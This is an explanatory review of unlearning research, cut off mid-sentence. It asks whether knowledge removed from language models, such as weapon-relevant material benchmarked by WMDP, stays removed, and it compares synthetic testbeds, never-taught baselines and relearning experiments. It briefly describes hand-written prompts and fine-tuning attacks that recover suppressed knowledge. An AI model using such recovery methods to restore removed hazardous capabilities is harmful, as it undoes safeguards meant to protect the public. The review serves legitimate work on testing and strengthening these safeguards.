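# Testing whether removed knowledge stays removed: synthetic testbeds for unlearning, filtering and relearning

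## What it means for knowledge to stay removed

In learning to predict very large amounts of text, a language model acquires facts and skills that its developer may not want it to have, such as a private person's address, a copyrighted novel, or laboratory techniques that would help someone build a weapon. Developers can alter the model after training so that it no longer produces this material (unlearning), leave the material out of the training text (data filtering), or confine it to a part of the model that they later delete (localisation). These methods are all restrictions, meaning measures intended to leave a model without certain knowledge.

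Researchers can fairly easily show that a restriction works on the day the developer applies it, but showing that it lasts is much harder because further training can bring the material back. They have therefore turned to small artificial worlds, in which they write every fact and know every sentence used in training.

### Weights, loss and the two sets

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly one node of the network acts on the next. During training, a program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token (a word or piece of a word) that follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. For language models it is usually cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct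 next token. The loss at a position is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that process billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips over weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the model on additional data, usually far less, to adapt it to some purpose. Both stages change the same weights by much the same procedure, which is why fine-tuning can undo what a developer did earlier.

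The forget set is the facts, texts or skills that the developer wants the model not to have, and the retain set is what the model should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) uses Korean text as the forget set and English text as the retain set. In a second experiment, the forget set is multiplication and division, and the retain set is addition and subtraction. The paper also distinguishes two meanings of "unlearning". In privacy work, the two sets together make up the training data, and the goal is to produce the model that would have resulted from training on the retain set alone. In work on dangerous capabilities, the sets contain examples that illustrate a skill, and these examples need not have appeared in the training data.

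People want restrictions to last for different reasons. Data protection law in the EU, the US and China now contains a right to be forgotten. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, cite this right as a motive for unlearning, since retraining from scratch costs too much. Others worry about dual-use knowledge, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) supplies expert-written multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Releasing a model's weights makes the problem worse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safeguards. A company that keeps its weights and sells fine-tuning as a service can still apply unlearning after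 the customer's training, just before serving the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* relied on that option when it excluded later fine-tuning from its threat model.

### How developers restrict a model

Many unlearning methods fine-tune the model on a loss with two parts, one that damages performance on the forget set and one that protects the retain set. Gradient difference does the damage by reversing a sign:

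Loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

Training lowers this total, so it raises the forget loss while keeping the retain loss down. The coefficient α sets the weight of the retain loss, and at α = 0 the method reduces to plain gradient ascent. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can always lower the total by making the forget predictions worse, and the formula contains no stopping criterion.

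Entropy maximisation trains the model towards a definite target on forget text, a uniform distribution in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The loss penalises the gap between the model's predictions and this distribution, so that ideally its predictions on forget text become uninformative.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. Each layer of a model turns the text so far into activations, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. RMU picks a layer and a random direction u, and pushes the activations on forget text towards a fixed multiple of u, while it keeps those on retain text close to the original model's:

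Loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model being trained, h₀ is those of the original model, and c is the chosen scale. If the method works, later layers receive roughly the same meaningless signal for every forget passage. *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced RMU, changed only three layers and acknowledged that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

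Data filtering removes documents before the model is trained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, searched their training documents for terms from a blocklist. They either removed documents with two or more hits immediately or, in a less strict version used for part of the data, sent them to a small classifier for review. Labelling is the weak point, since pretraining sets contain hundreds of millions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that when that classifier catches 98% of the target documents, its precision is 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

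Localisation is an attempt to tolerate such labelling errors. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which weights each piece of training text may update. The later version by Shilov and colleagues reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the forget set. Text labelled as forget material updates only the reserved weights. Text labelled as retain material passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the other weights learn to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Forget text that nobody labelled also tends to train the reserved weights. This effect, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption, is what makes the method attractive compared with filtering.

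### Four claims of rising strength

A developer who reports that some knowledge is gone may mean any of the following:

1. The model does not show the knowledge.
2. Prompting cannot bring it out.
3. The weights do not contain it.
4. Bringing it back costs at least as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.

An ordinary exam is enough to check the first. On the biology questions of *The WMDP Benchmark*, RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where blind guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) accept this kind of removal as a defence in copyright cases, where the complainant has to show that the model reproduces the text.

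The second claim has to hold against deliberate attempts to break it. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports an automated search for adversarial prompts on two questions. The search succeeded against the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it got only gibberish from the unlearned model. However, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to hand-written attacks that get past RMU and note that nobody can try every prompt. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes another failure, in which models no longer recall a fact directly but can still recover it by reasoning over related facts. A prompt that contains the removed material is a separate matter, because a model can answer from the prompt without having the knowledge in its weights.

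#### What it would mean for the weights not to contain a fact

Deeb and Roger make the third claim precise using the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. In an imagined alternative world, the correct answer is 1949 and the training text reflects that, but the training and unlearning procedures are the same. If unlearning removed the answer, the weights from the two worlds should differ only through the randomness of training, so someone who inspected them could do no better than a coin toss at telling which world they came from.

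Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning process. Then U fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the value runs from 0, when the weights give no clue, to 1, when they settle the question.

This condition is stricter than a low score. Suppose gradient difference leaves a model that always answers 1949, so its accuracy on the question is zero. In the other world, the same procedure would leave a model that always answers 1948, so the answer can still be fully recovered from the weights. The target should therefore be chance performance, and a score well below chance is a warning sign.

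Deeb and Roger also state that the definition applies only to facts that nobody could practically guess. A model that still knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out that it was founded a million years ago, and no one should expect unlearning to change that.

A tester cannot compute this quantity directly, because it describes many possible training runs and the tester usually has one set of weights, so testers have to rely on indirect signs. *The WMDP Benchmark* used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read answers off the activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance on RMU models, and the paper took this to suggest that RMU does more than hide the information. That reading was too generous, because probes can miss information that is present in the weights, as Deeb and Roger note. Their own test retrains a model on some of the removed facts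 and asks it about the others. It recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with theory. It separates a model's backbone, which produces the internal representations, from its decoder, which turns them into output. Making the decoder insensitive to a concept can reduce what the output reveals about it almost to nothing, but the information in the representations depends only on the backbone and stays above zero.

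Shkabrii and colleagues penalise statistical dependence between the last-layer representation of a forget passage and the next token. They prove that this dependence, multiplied by a factor that varies with the model, limits how much better than guessing the model can reproduce forgotten tokens. The proof supports the first claim, but it applies only to the model as it stands. It does not show what earlier layers hold or what a round of fine-tuning would do.

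#### Why the fourth claim is about cost

No restriction of this kind makes a fact impossible to learn. Anyone with the weights and enough text about the World Health Organization can teach a capable model its founding date, so the return of knowledge under training doesn't by itself show that the knowledge was still there. The test is whether it returns sooner than in a never-taught model, one trained in the same way but without the forget set. Deeb and Roger object to earlier work that counted fine-tuning steps because, without such a baseline, the number of steps can't show whether the information was hidden or gone.

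The fourth claim also covers leftovers that the third would miss. A model might lose every removed birth date but keep the internal machinery for linking names to dates. Its weights would then contain none of the answers but would still help it relearn them faster. But a developer can appear to meet the fourth claim without removing anything, because some methods aim to make fine-tuning itself difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one of these and recovered the information after a wider search over training settings, so an estimate of how hard relearning is depends on the most efficient attack tried so far.

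How much a developer should promise depends on the threat. Shankar and colleagues use "true forgetting" only for a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They argue that hazardous knowledge and deliberately planted backdoors call for true forgetting, but that none of the methods they review achieves it. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of unlearning, calls suppression the more pragmatic goal, because irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee and attempting it may make the model less useful. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they argue that "hard enough" is difficult to assess and that testers have tended to overestimate how hard the information is to reach. That is a good reason to test for removal even where suppression would suffice.

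### Why models trained on web text cannot settle the stronger claims

The third and fourth claims both compare the restricted model with one trained without the material, or on a different answer. With web text, nobody can say with confidence what such a model would be like. Training sets draw on the whole internet, and Bengio and colleagues note that the public knows little about how most advanced models are made. Even a developer with all the files cannot label them all correctly.

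A model that has unlearned a fact may give the right answer again after a little fine-tuning on other material. The fact may have survived in the weights. It may have come from a document left out of the forget set, which the unlearning never touched. Or the fine-tuning text may have revealed the fact. Deeb and Roger had to filter the WMDP questions because some drew on the same pieces of information. An outside tester often cannot tell these explanations apart.

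Cost is the other obstacle. A never-taught copy requires a second pretraining run, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues did pretrain several 6.9-billion-parameter models, with and without filtering, which is about as close as work on web text has come to a never-taught copy. But their filter was imperfect, so the filtered models may still have been trained on some of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

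In an artificial world, the experimenter writes the facts, so a model trained on nothing else cannot have learned them from another source. The experimenter can also carry out the thought experiment by changing 1948 to 1949 and training again. This is practical because the models are small. Cloud and colleagues used 28 million parameters for their experiment on machine-written children's stories, and Shilov and colleagues used 64 million for an English and Spanish version. However, a model of that size trained on simple stories may store and lose knowledge differently from a large one trained on the web.

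## Designing the artificial world and putting the knowledge into it

The designer of an artificial world must choose what kind of facts it contains, how often and in what wording the model reads them, and whether the model learns them while being trained from scratch or in later fine-tuning. Each choice affects how hard the knowledge is to remove, so two tests of the same unlearning method can give different results just because their designs differ.

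### What kind of knowledge

The simplest worlds consist of unrelated random facts. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of twelve. The model learns the cities of 108 of them, 48 in the forget set and 60 in the retain set, and never reads about the other 48. The cities are equally common and a name gives no clue to the city, so a model without the knowledge should be right one time in twelve. Every city is also a single token, so an ordinary question and a probe on the activations measure the same thing. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays have a similar advantage.

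Scores from small worlds are noisy, however. Random guessing on 48 people gives four right answers on average, and that number typically varies by about two. Kaleem's never-taught models scored between 2% and 6%, a little under the 8.3% expected from guessing.

The number of never-taught facts matters as well, as Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found. They taught small models four facts that they later tried to remove. Then they ranked each unlearned model's loss on those four against its loss on similar facts that they had kept out of all training. With m removed facts and n never-taught ones, the smallest p-value this rank test can give is

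1 / C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. Four of each gives 1/70. Yang and Yeung were judging up to 20 unlearned models at a time and needed 1/400, so their test could not have rejected any of their 820 candidates, however much those models remembered. With 16 never-taught facts the limit fell to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498. Extra never-taught facts are almost free, since the experimenter only has to query the model about them. A larger forget set changes what the model learns.

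One fact can also imply another. For example, someone who knows the address of Mary's office can work out who employs her. Designers can deliberately build such links into an artificial world.

In other worlds, the knowledge is a skill or a whole language. Lee and colleagues used multiplication and division, as well as Korean, and Shilov and colleagues used Spanish. A model that has learned to multiply can solve problems it has never seen, so the tester has to score it on new ones. No formula gives the loss that a model without Korean should have on Korean text, so the tester has to measure it on a model that was never taught Korean.

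### Behemoth: a world with its own language

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) uses an invented vocabulary as well as invented facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, as in a knowledge graph. The triple (125, 2, 48) means that relation 2 of subject 125 has the value 48, just as (Mary, employer, Acme) would mean that Mary's employer is Acme. A fixed template with a few filler tokens turns each triple into a sentence.

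Each token belongs to only one of four groups: subjects, relations, objects or grammar. In English, "Paris" can be a birthplace, a first name and part of a book title, so damage to one fact may spread to unrelated facts that share the word. Here, damage can't spread through a token shared between groups. Some sharing remains within each group, because most subjects and objects are pairs of tokens drawn from common pools.

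Iofinova and Alistarh trained Pythia-31m, a network with 31 million parameters in six blocks, from random starting weights. Each of 120,000 subjects has six relations, for a total of 720,000 facts, and each relation takes one of 400 values at random. They shuffled each sentence individually so that neighbouring sentences gave no clue to its answer. After 460 passes through the data, which took about a day on one graphics card, the model answered 95% of questions correctly. They had searched for a number of subjects that would leave accuracy high but imperfect, as a sign that the model was near its storage capacity.

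They then fine-tuned the model to give different answers. The smallest edit changed one fact. Two others changed ten facts at once, either all from one value to the same new value or each to a different one. The largest edit, their version of forgetting, trained the model to give one fixed value for relation 1 whatever the subject. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which limits the change in each weight matrix to a chosen rank (a lower rank means a simpler change). For single facts they also tried ROME, which calculates a direct change to a layer's weights.

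#### Independent facts

In the basic world, where no fact implies another, LoRA at rank 32 was enough to change one fact or make ten identical changes while keeping accuracy on other facts high, but ten different changes needed rank 64. ROME failed on about 5% of single edits.

Forgetting a relation did much more damage to the model's other knowledge. Fine-tuning on only 5% of the facts in relation 1 spread the fixed answer to nearly all subjects, but accuracy on everything else fell to between 70% and 80%. Iofinova and Alistarh found this surprising. The model could have left its stored facts alone and learned to output one value whenever the question contained relation 1, which looks like a small change.

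#### Correlated facts

In the second world, relations 1 and 2 each have two possible values and always match, so either answer reveals the other. ROME succeeded on every edit to relation 1, but the matching fact in relation 2 changed only 90% of the time.

The gap was widest in the forgetting experiment. Full fine-tuning removed nearly all the answers for relation 1 and left relation 2 almost intact, while at lower ranks the model also lost more of relation 2. The choice of layers had a similar effect. By the mutual-information standard, full fine-tuning clearly failed to remove the knowledge, because the missing answers can be recovered by asking about relation 2, though a test of relation 1 alone would not have detected this.

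Half of the fine-tuning sentences came from other relations, to preserve the model's knowledge of them. Any sentences from relation 2 would have trained the model to keep the information that the edit was meant to erase. Anyone who builds linked facts into an artificial world therefore has to decide in advance whether those facts belong in the forget set, the retain set or neither.

#### Nested facts

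In the third artificial world, some facts follow from others. For example, Mary works at Acme and Acme is in Springfield, so Mary lives in Springfield. The model reads all three statements during training. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed the fact corresponding to Mary's employer, the fact corresponding to her home almost never changed. Making the model forget the whole employer relation did not affect the homes either.

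#### Where the edits took hold

Training only the attention layers or only the MLP layers (the two main parts of a block) in a single block was enough to change one fact. To see where the model stored facts, the experimenters copied activations from a run on one question into a run on another and checked where this restored the first question's answer. They found no sign that different relations occupied different layers. The method pointed to the first layer, which was the best place to apply ROME, but it did not reliably identify the best layers for fine-tuning. Localisation by relation would have had little separation to exploit, at least in a model whose training did nothing to keep the relations apart.

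Behemoth tests editing. Iofinova and Alistarh did not train a second model that was never taught the erased answers, which would have meant repeating the training without relation 1 and taken about another day. They also did not check whether the edited model relearned the erased answers faster than it learned new ones.

### How full the model is

A random choice among 400 values carries log₂(400), or about 8.64 bits, of information. The answers in the basic world therefore come to

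720,000 × 8.64 ≈ 6.2 million bits

or 0.2 bits per parameter. Iofinova and Alistarh give a larger figure, 21 million bits or 0.65 per parameter, because they also count the labels of the subject and the relation. For a test of removal the smaller figure is more useful, since the question already supplies both labels and the model only has to produce the value.

Both figures look low for a model that is supposed to be full. Iofinova and Alistarh cite an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter from other work and suggest that their model stores such symmetrical data inefficiently. Part of the gap may also come from which parameters are counted. Six blocks of this width normally contain about 4.7 million weights, and most of the other parameters in Pythia-31m are in the tables that convert tokens into activations and back. The answers take up about 1.3 bits per weight if only the blocks are counted.

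The other two worlds support the idea of a limit. In the correlated world, the model reached 98% accuracy with 170,000 subjects, each with one two-way choice and four 400-way choices, or 6.0 million bits in total. In the nested world, it reached 97% with only 80,000 subjects. If the model worked out each implied fact from the chain, it needed to store only about 4.2 million bits for the nested world. If it memorised every implied fact separately, the total is 6.7 million, much closer to the totals for the other two worlds. So the model probably learned Mary's home as a separate fact, which would explain why changing her employer had no effect on it.

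This limit depends on training time as well as size. In the basic world, 1,000 passes raised accuracy to 98%.

A full model probably responds to unlearning differently from one with spare capacity. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that a network with more features than dimensions represents them in overlapping directions. An update aimed at one entity also shifts others whose directions overlap with it. Removal should therefore damage more of the retain set in a full model, and later training on other material may gradually erase what remains of the forget set.

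*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) points out that when a model has more parameters than it needs, many settings of the weights fit the retained data equally well, and some apparently valid solutions still leak the forget set. A performance test may not reveal this leak. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) found that extra parameters improved unlearning by performance-based measures, but it studied classification networks, not language models.

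Forgetting a relation in Behemoth does heavy damage, as we would expect if crowding were the cause, but Iofinova and Alistarh did not test the same facts in a larger model. Without that comparison, we can't assume that a restriction will survive or fail in a model with plenty of spare capacity just because it did so in a nearly full 31-million-parameter model.

### How often, in what words and in what company

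Behemoth presents every fact equally often, whereas web text repeats some facts thousands of times and mentions others once. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) reproduced this difference with 10,000 invented biographies, which include details such as a person's birthday, university and employer. They trained four models from scratch, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on data in which one group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest.

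The training data included every biography, but questions and answers about only half of the people. By the end of training, the models could answer roughly 80% of questions about the other half, which shows that they could use facts from the biographies in a new format. Krishnan and colleagues then used only question-answer pairs to unlearn one attribute at a time, and tested the models on both answering questions and completing the original biographies.

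When the 20-million-parameter model unlearned employers by gradient ascent, its score on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people, but its biography-completion score stayed about 20 percentage points higher for frequent people than for rare ones. Training the model to answer "I don't know" lowered biography completion even less, never below 98%. Larger models lost more of their ability to answer the questions but kept more of the biographies, as one would expect if spare capacity makes it easier to hide knowledge without erasing it.

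Krishnan and colleagues found a similar frequency effect in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, when they compared common and rare real-world facts such as the capitals of countries. This gives the result from the artificial world some real-world support. An unlearning method will look better on a forget set of only rare facts than on one of well-known facts.

Wording may account for part of the effect, because the extra biographies used freshly chosen templates, which gave the frequent group more varied text as well as more of it. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied wording directly by fine-tuning models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on facts about invented people, with each fact presented in either one text or three paraphrases. The paper's score measures how much of the retain set a model still knows as it loses the forget set,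 and 0.5 means that it loses both at the same rate.

Wu and colleagues found that facts with three paraphrases were harder to unlearn. Paraphrasing only the retain set made unlearning easier, because the model retained that material better. Unlearning also worked better when everything was paraphrased than when each fact had one text. They suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way, but they did not test that explanation. The experiment also does not separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, because each paraphrased fact appeared in three texts instead of one. Adding a condition with three identical copies of each text would separate the two.

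How facts were grouped into texts made a larger difference. When Wu and colleagues put several facts in one passage and tried to remove only some of them, the score stayed near 0.5 in almost every case, meaning the methods erased facts in the retain set about as fast as those in the forget set. With one fact per text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. Removing all the facts in a passage was easier than removing only some, and giving each fact its own sentence within the passage also helped.

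Real documents usually mix facts that a developer would want to remove with others worth keeping. A world with one fact per sentence, like Behemoth, leaves out this difficulty. When two benchmarks rank a method differently, the first thing to compare is how their training text was written.

### Adding the facts to a finished model

Training from scratch limits most experimenters to small models. The usual alternative is to fine-tune a finished model on invented facts. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known dataset of this kind, with 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors, or 4,000 pairs in all. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors and keep the rest.

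GPT-4 wrote the profiles. In a first trial set of 50 authors, most birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, and book titles often repeated words such as "echoes" and "whispers". A model with similar biases could have guessed some answers without learning them. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

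The word-overlap score between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 after five passes. The starting score was probably this high because answers in full sentences repeat much of the question. So TOFU has no simple chance level like Kaleem's one in twelve, and a tester has to find out how a model that never read about the authors would score.

Maini and colleagues supply such a model by fine-tuning only on the authors to be kept. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio:

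truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased right answer

Each probability is adjusted for answer length. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the never-taught model, and a p-value above 0.05 means that the test detects no significant difference between them. None of the four unlearning methods tested reached this level when forgetting two authors. With larger forget sets, some methods did, but only after the models had become close to useless.

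Other groups have extended this method. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and submits up to 300 removal requests one after another.

#### Are fine-tuned facts too easy to remove?

Critics object that facts added by brief fine-tuning may be less connected to the model's other knowledge than facts learned in pretraining. *PULSE* (2025) noted that TOFU and similar benchmarks tested only knowledge added by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two kinds directly in models that take both images and text, using real faces and landmarks for the pretrained knowledge and invented people and landmarks for the fine-tuned knowledge.

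With the same unlearning method and settings, performance on the invented items dropped sharply within the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real items declined much more slowly. The difference was smaller but in the same direction when averaged over eight methods.

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. For a fine-tuned fact there is always a free solution, which is to go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For a pretrained fact no such earlier model is at hand, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, removal must cost something:

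loss of retained knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

Here γ is how far the score on the target knowledge must fall, and K is the most that score can change per unit of weight movement, so the weights must move at least γ/K. The constant μ sets how steeply retained knowledge declines as the weights move from their starting point, and ε₀ limits how much a small move could improve retained knowledge. The bound is positive when ε₀ is small enough.

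The proof is weaker evidence than the experiment because it assumes that the penalty on retained knowledge grows with the square of the distance moved, in every direction, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong.

Rolling the model back to its state before training also stops being a solution if the experimenter teaches the retain set in the same round as the forget set, because the rollback then erases both. TOFU teaches its other fictitious authors this way. Yang and Yeung deliberately taught both sets together and measured the effect. After a full rollback, the loss on the retain facts was 6.6, compared with 2.4 for a model that had learned only those facts.

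The stage of training is only one possible explanation for the difference in speed. A famous landmark probably appears far more often, and in far more ways, in pretraining data than an invented one does in a fine-tuning set. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequency alone makes facts harder to unlearn. Chew and colleagues also used LoRA both to add the invented facts and to unlearn them, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

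Invented facts still give the experimenter the control that makes artificial worlds useful, including a chance level that can be calculated or measured. When the facts are added by fine-tuning, producing a model that was never taught them also takes little compute, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

The two points are compatible if testers give more weight to failures than to successes. If fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, a method that fails to remove them will probably fail on pretrained knowledge too, but success on TOFU is little evidence that a method can remove pretrained knowledge.

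#### Inserting facts during pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this trade-off by placing known texts inside ordinary pretraining data. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, and randomly assigned biographies, book passages and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts. For each main model, they trained a matching one without the insertions to serve as a never-taught model.

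Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory by the end, while texts confined to the last quarter were easier to extract than the same texts spread throughout. Knowledge that survives pretraining was therefore probably repeated throughout the data. Facts added by fine-tuning resemble the last-quarter texts because the model has only just learned them. Wei and colleagues measured memorisation, not unlearning, so their results don't show whether facts learned late are also easier to remove. Their models could be used to test this directly, by comparing how easily the same biographies are removed when they appear equally often but at different points in training.

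### The testbeds side by side

The testbeds with the tightest control over what the model reads lack a never-taught model, although theirs would be among the cheapest to train.

| Testbed | Knowledge | Model size (parameters) | How the model learned it | Never-taught model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iofinova and Alistarh | 720,000 random facts, plus correlated and nested versions | 31 million | From scratch | No |
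| Krishnan and colleagues | 10,000 invented biographies, some ten times as frequent | 20 to 210 million | From scratch | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Biographies, book passages and test questions, each inserted 0 to 256 times | 1 and 8 billion | Inserted into pretraining on web text | Yes |
| Yang and Yeung | Small sets of invented facts | 360 million to 1.7 billion | Continued pretraining | Yes |
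| Kaleem | Birth cities of 108 invented people | 124 and 596 million | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Maini and colleagues | 4,000 question-answer pairs on 200 invented authors | 1.3 and 7 billion | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | 862 facts about 100 invented people, and reworded TOFU authors | 2 to 7 billion | Fine-tuning | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts | Up to 14 billion | Fine-tuning | Yes |

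## The comparison model that never learned the material

Suppose an unlearned model correctly answers 10% of the questions about its forget set, and a short round of further training raises this to 55%. To judge whether the knowledge was still in the weights, a tester has to give the same further training to a model that never learned the material and compare the two models' scores.

Relearn time, an older measure, leaves out the comparison with a model that never learned the material. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines it as the number of passes through the removed data that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy. A short time is supposed to indicate leftover information, but six passes would be suspiciously fast only if a never-taught model needed far more, say sixty rather than seven. The Anamnesis Index, which the survey also covers, divides the unlearned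 model's relearn time by that of a model retrained without the data. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains.

### How far a never-taught model gets on its own

Image classifiers give some of the clearest numbers because they take little compute to retrain. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) retrained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with one category left out, and repeated this for ten different categories. As expected, the retrained networks recognised 0% of the images in the missing category.

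Then they updated only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into category scores, without using any real images. They generated random feature vectors, labeled the ones the network classified with the least confidence as the missing category, and used the ones it classified with the most confidence to preserve the other categories. Accuracy on real images of the missing category rose to 46.7% on average, and to 80% for one category. Features that distinguish 99 categories are evidently also quite useful for distinguishing the hundredth.

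Without that baseline, the results for unlearned networks would be easy to misread. A network that had unlearned a category by simple fine-tuning recovered 33.5% on average, which is less than the never-taught networks reached, so the recovery doesn't show that unlearning failed. With another method, Bad Teacher, the network recovered 97.1%, and comparison with the baseline suggests that it had kept some knowledge of the category.

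In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used unusual photographs of aeroplanes as the forget set. A network retrained without them still recognised about half, because it had learned from photographs of other aeroplanes, and the unlearned networks scored about the same. After fine-tuning on the retain set alone, many of the unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained one stayed at 50%. The fine-tuning data could not have taught the missing half, so Siddiqui and colleagues could attribute the recovery to the unlearning methods.

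The difference between unlearned and retrained networks appeared only with unusual photographs. Both behaved alike on typical aeroplanes, since any network that can recognise aeroplanes will recognise a typical one. Artificial worlds built from random facts avoid this problem.

### The oracle-matching experiment

Lee and colleagues tested whether further training is unnecessary when a restricted model already gives the same outputs as a never-taught one. They tested this under the most favourable conditions possible, by training a model in each of two worlds to imitate the never-taught model directly. They call the never-taught model the oracle.

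| | Language world | Arithmetic world |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
| Forget set | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Training of the original model | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | 1,000 steps on a mixture of one quarter arithmetic (all four operations) and three quarters English |
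| Training of the never-taught model | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps on a mixture of one eighth addition and subtraction and seven eighths English |
| Relearning data | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens, one quarter of them multiplication and division |

A program generated the arithmetic, partly as bare equations and partly as word problems about things like sharing cookies. Numbers went up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division, and no division left a remainder.

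#### Matching the outputs

Lee and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. Here the teacher was the never-taught model. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at each position in the text is

D = Σ p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token x, p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. The divergence is zero only if the two agree on every token.

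The matching text included both the retain set and the forget set. The student therefore learned to respond to Korean as if it had never been taught any.

Each world had two students. The trained student started as the original model, with its knowledge of Korean or multiplication intact. The random student had the same architecture but started from random weights. The divergence fell to nearly zero for both students.

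#### Relearning

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained student, the random student and the never-taught model on the forget set for 500 steps. In the language world this came to less than 1% of the Korean text the original model had read. They repeated each run at ten learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and measured performance every five steps. Their main comparison uses the best result from any of the ten rates at each measurement, because someone trying to restore the knowledge would look for the most effective setting.

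In both worlds, the trained student relearned much faster than the never-taught model at every learning rate. The random student relearned at about the same pace as the never-taught model.

The random student is an important control. Both students read Korean text during the matching, and a sceptic could suspect that this reading taught them something. But the random student read the same text and gained no noticeable advantage from it. What set the trained student apart was its starting weights, which imitation had evidently changed too little to remove what they held. (The random student's slow relearning also suggested a remedy, which is to distil an unlearned model into a fresh one.)

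#### What this proves about tests of behaviour

Two models can give almost identical outputs on the forget and retain sets and still differ greatly in how easily they relearn. A test that only compares outputs on such text therefore cannot show that knowledge is gone, however many questions it includes. This applies to the statistical test in TOFU, which compares an unlearned model's answers with those of a model that was never taught the material. A model that matched the never-taught model's outputs as closely as the trained student does would presumably pass.

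The experiment is a counterexample, so it doesn't show that every unlearning method leaves knowledge behind. It also doesn't rule out that an unusual prompt could have exposed the trained student, because two models can disagree on rare passages even when their average divergence is close to zero. But developers who unlearn a real model have no never-taught model to imitate, and usually have to use a cruder approximation of its behaviour. If imitating a never-taught model this closely isn't enough to remove knowledge, there is little reason to trust the approximation because of its outputs.

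### Excess recovery

The simplest way to use a never-taught model is to subtract its gain from the restricted model's gain:

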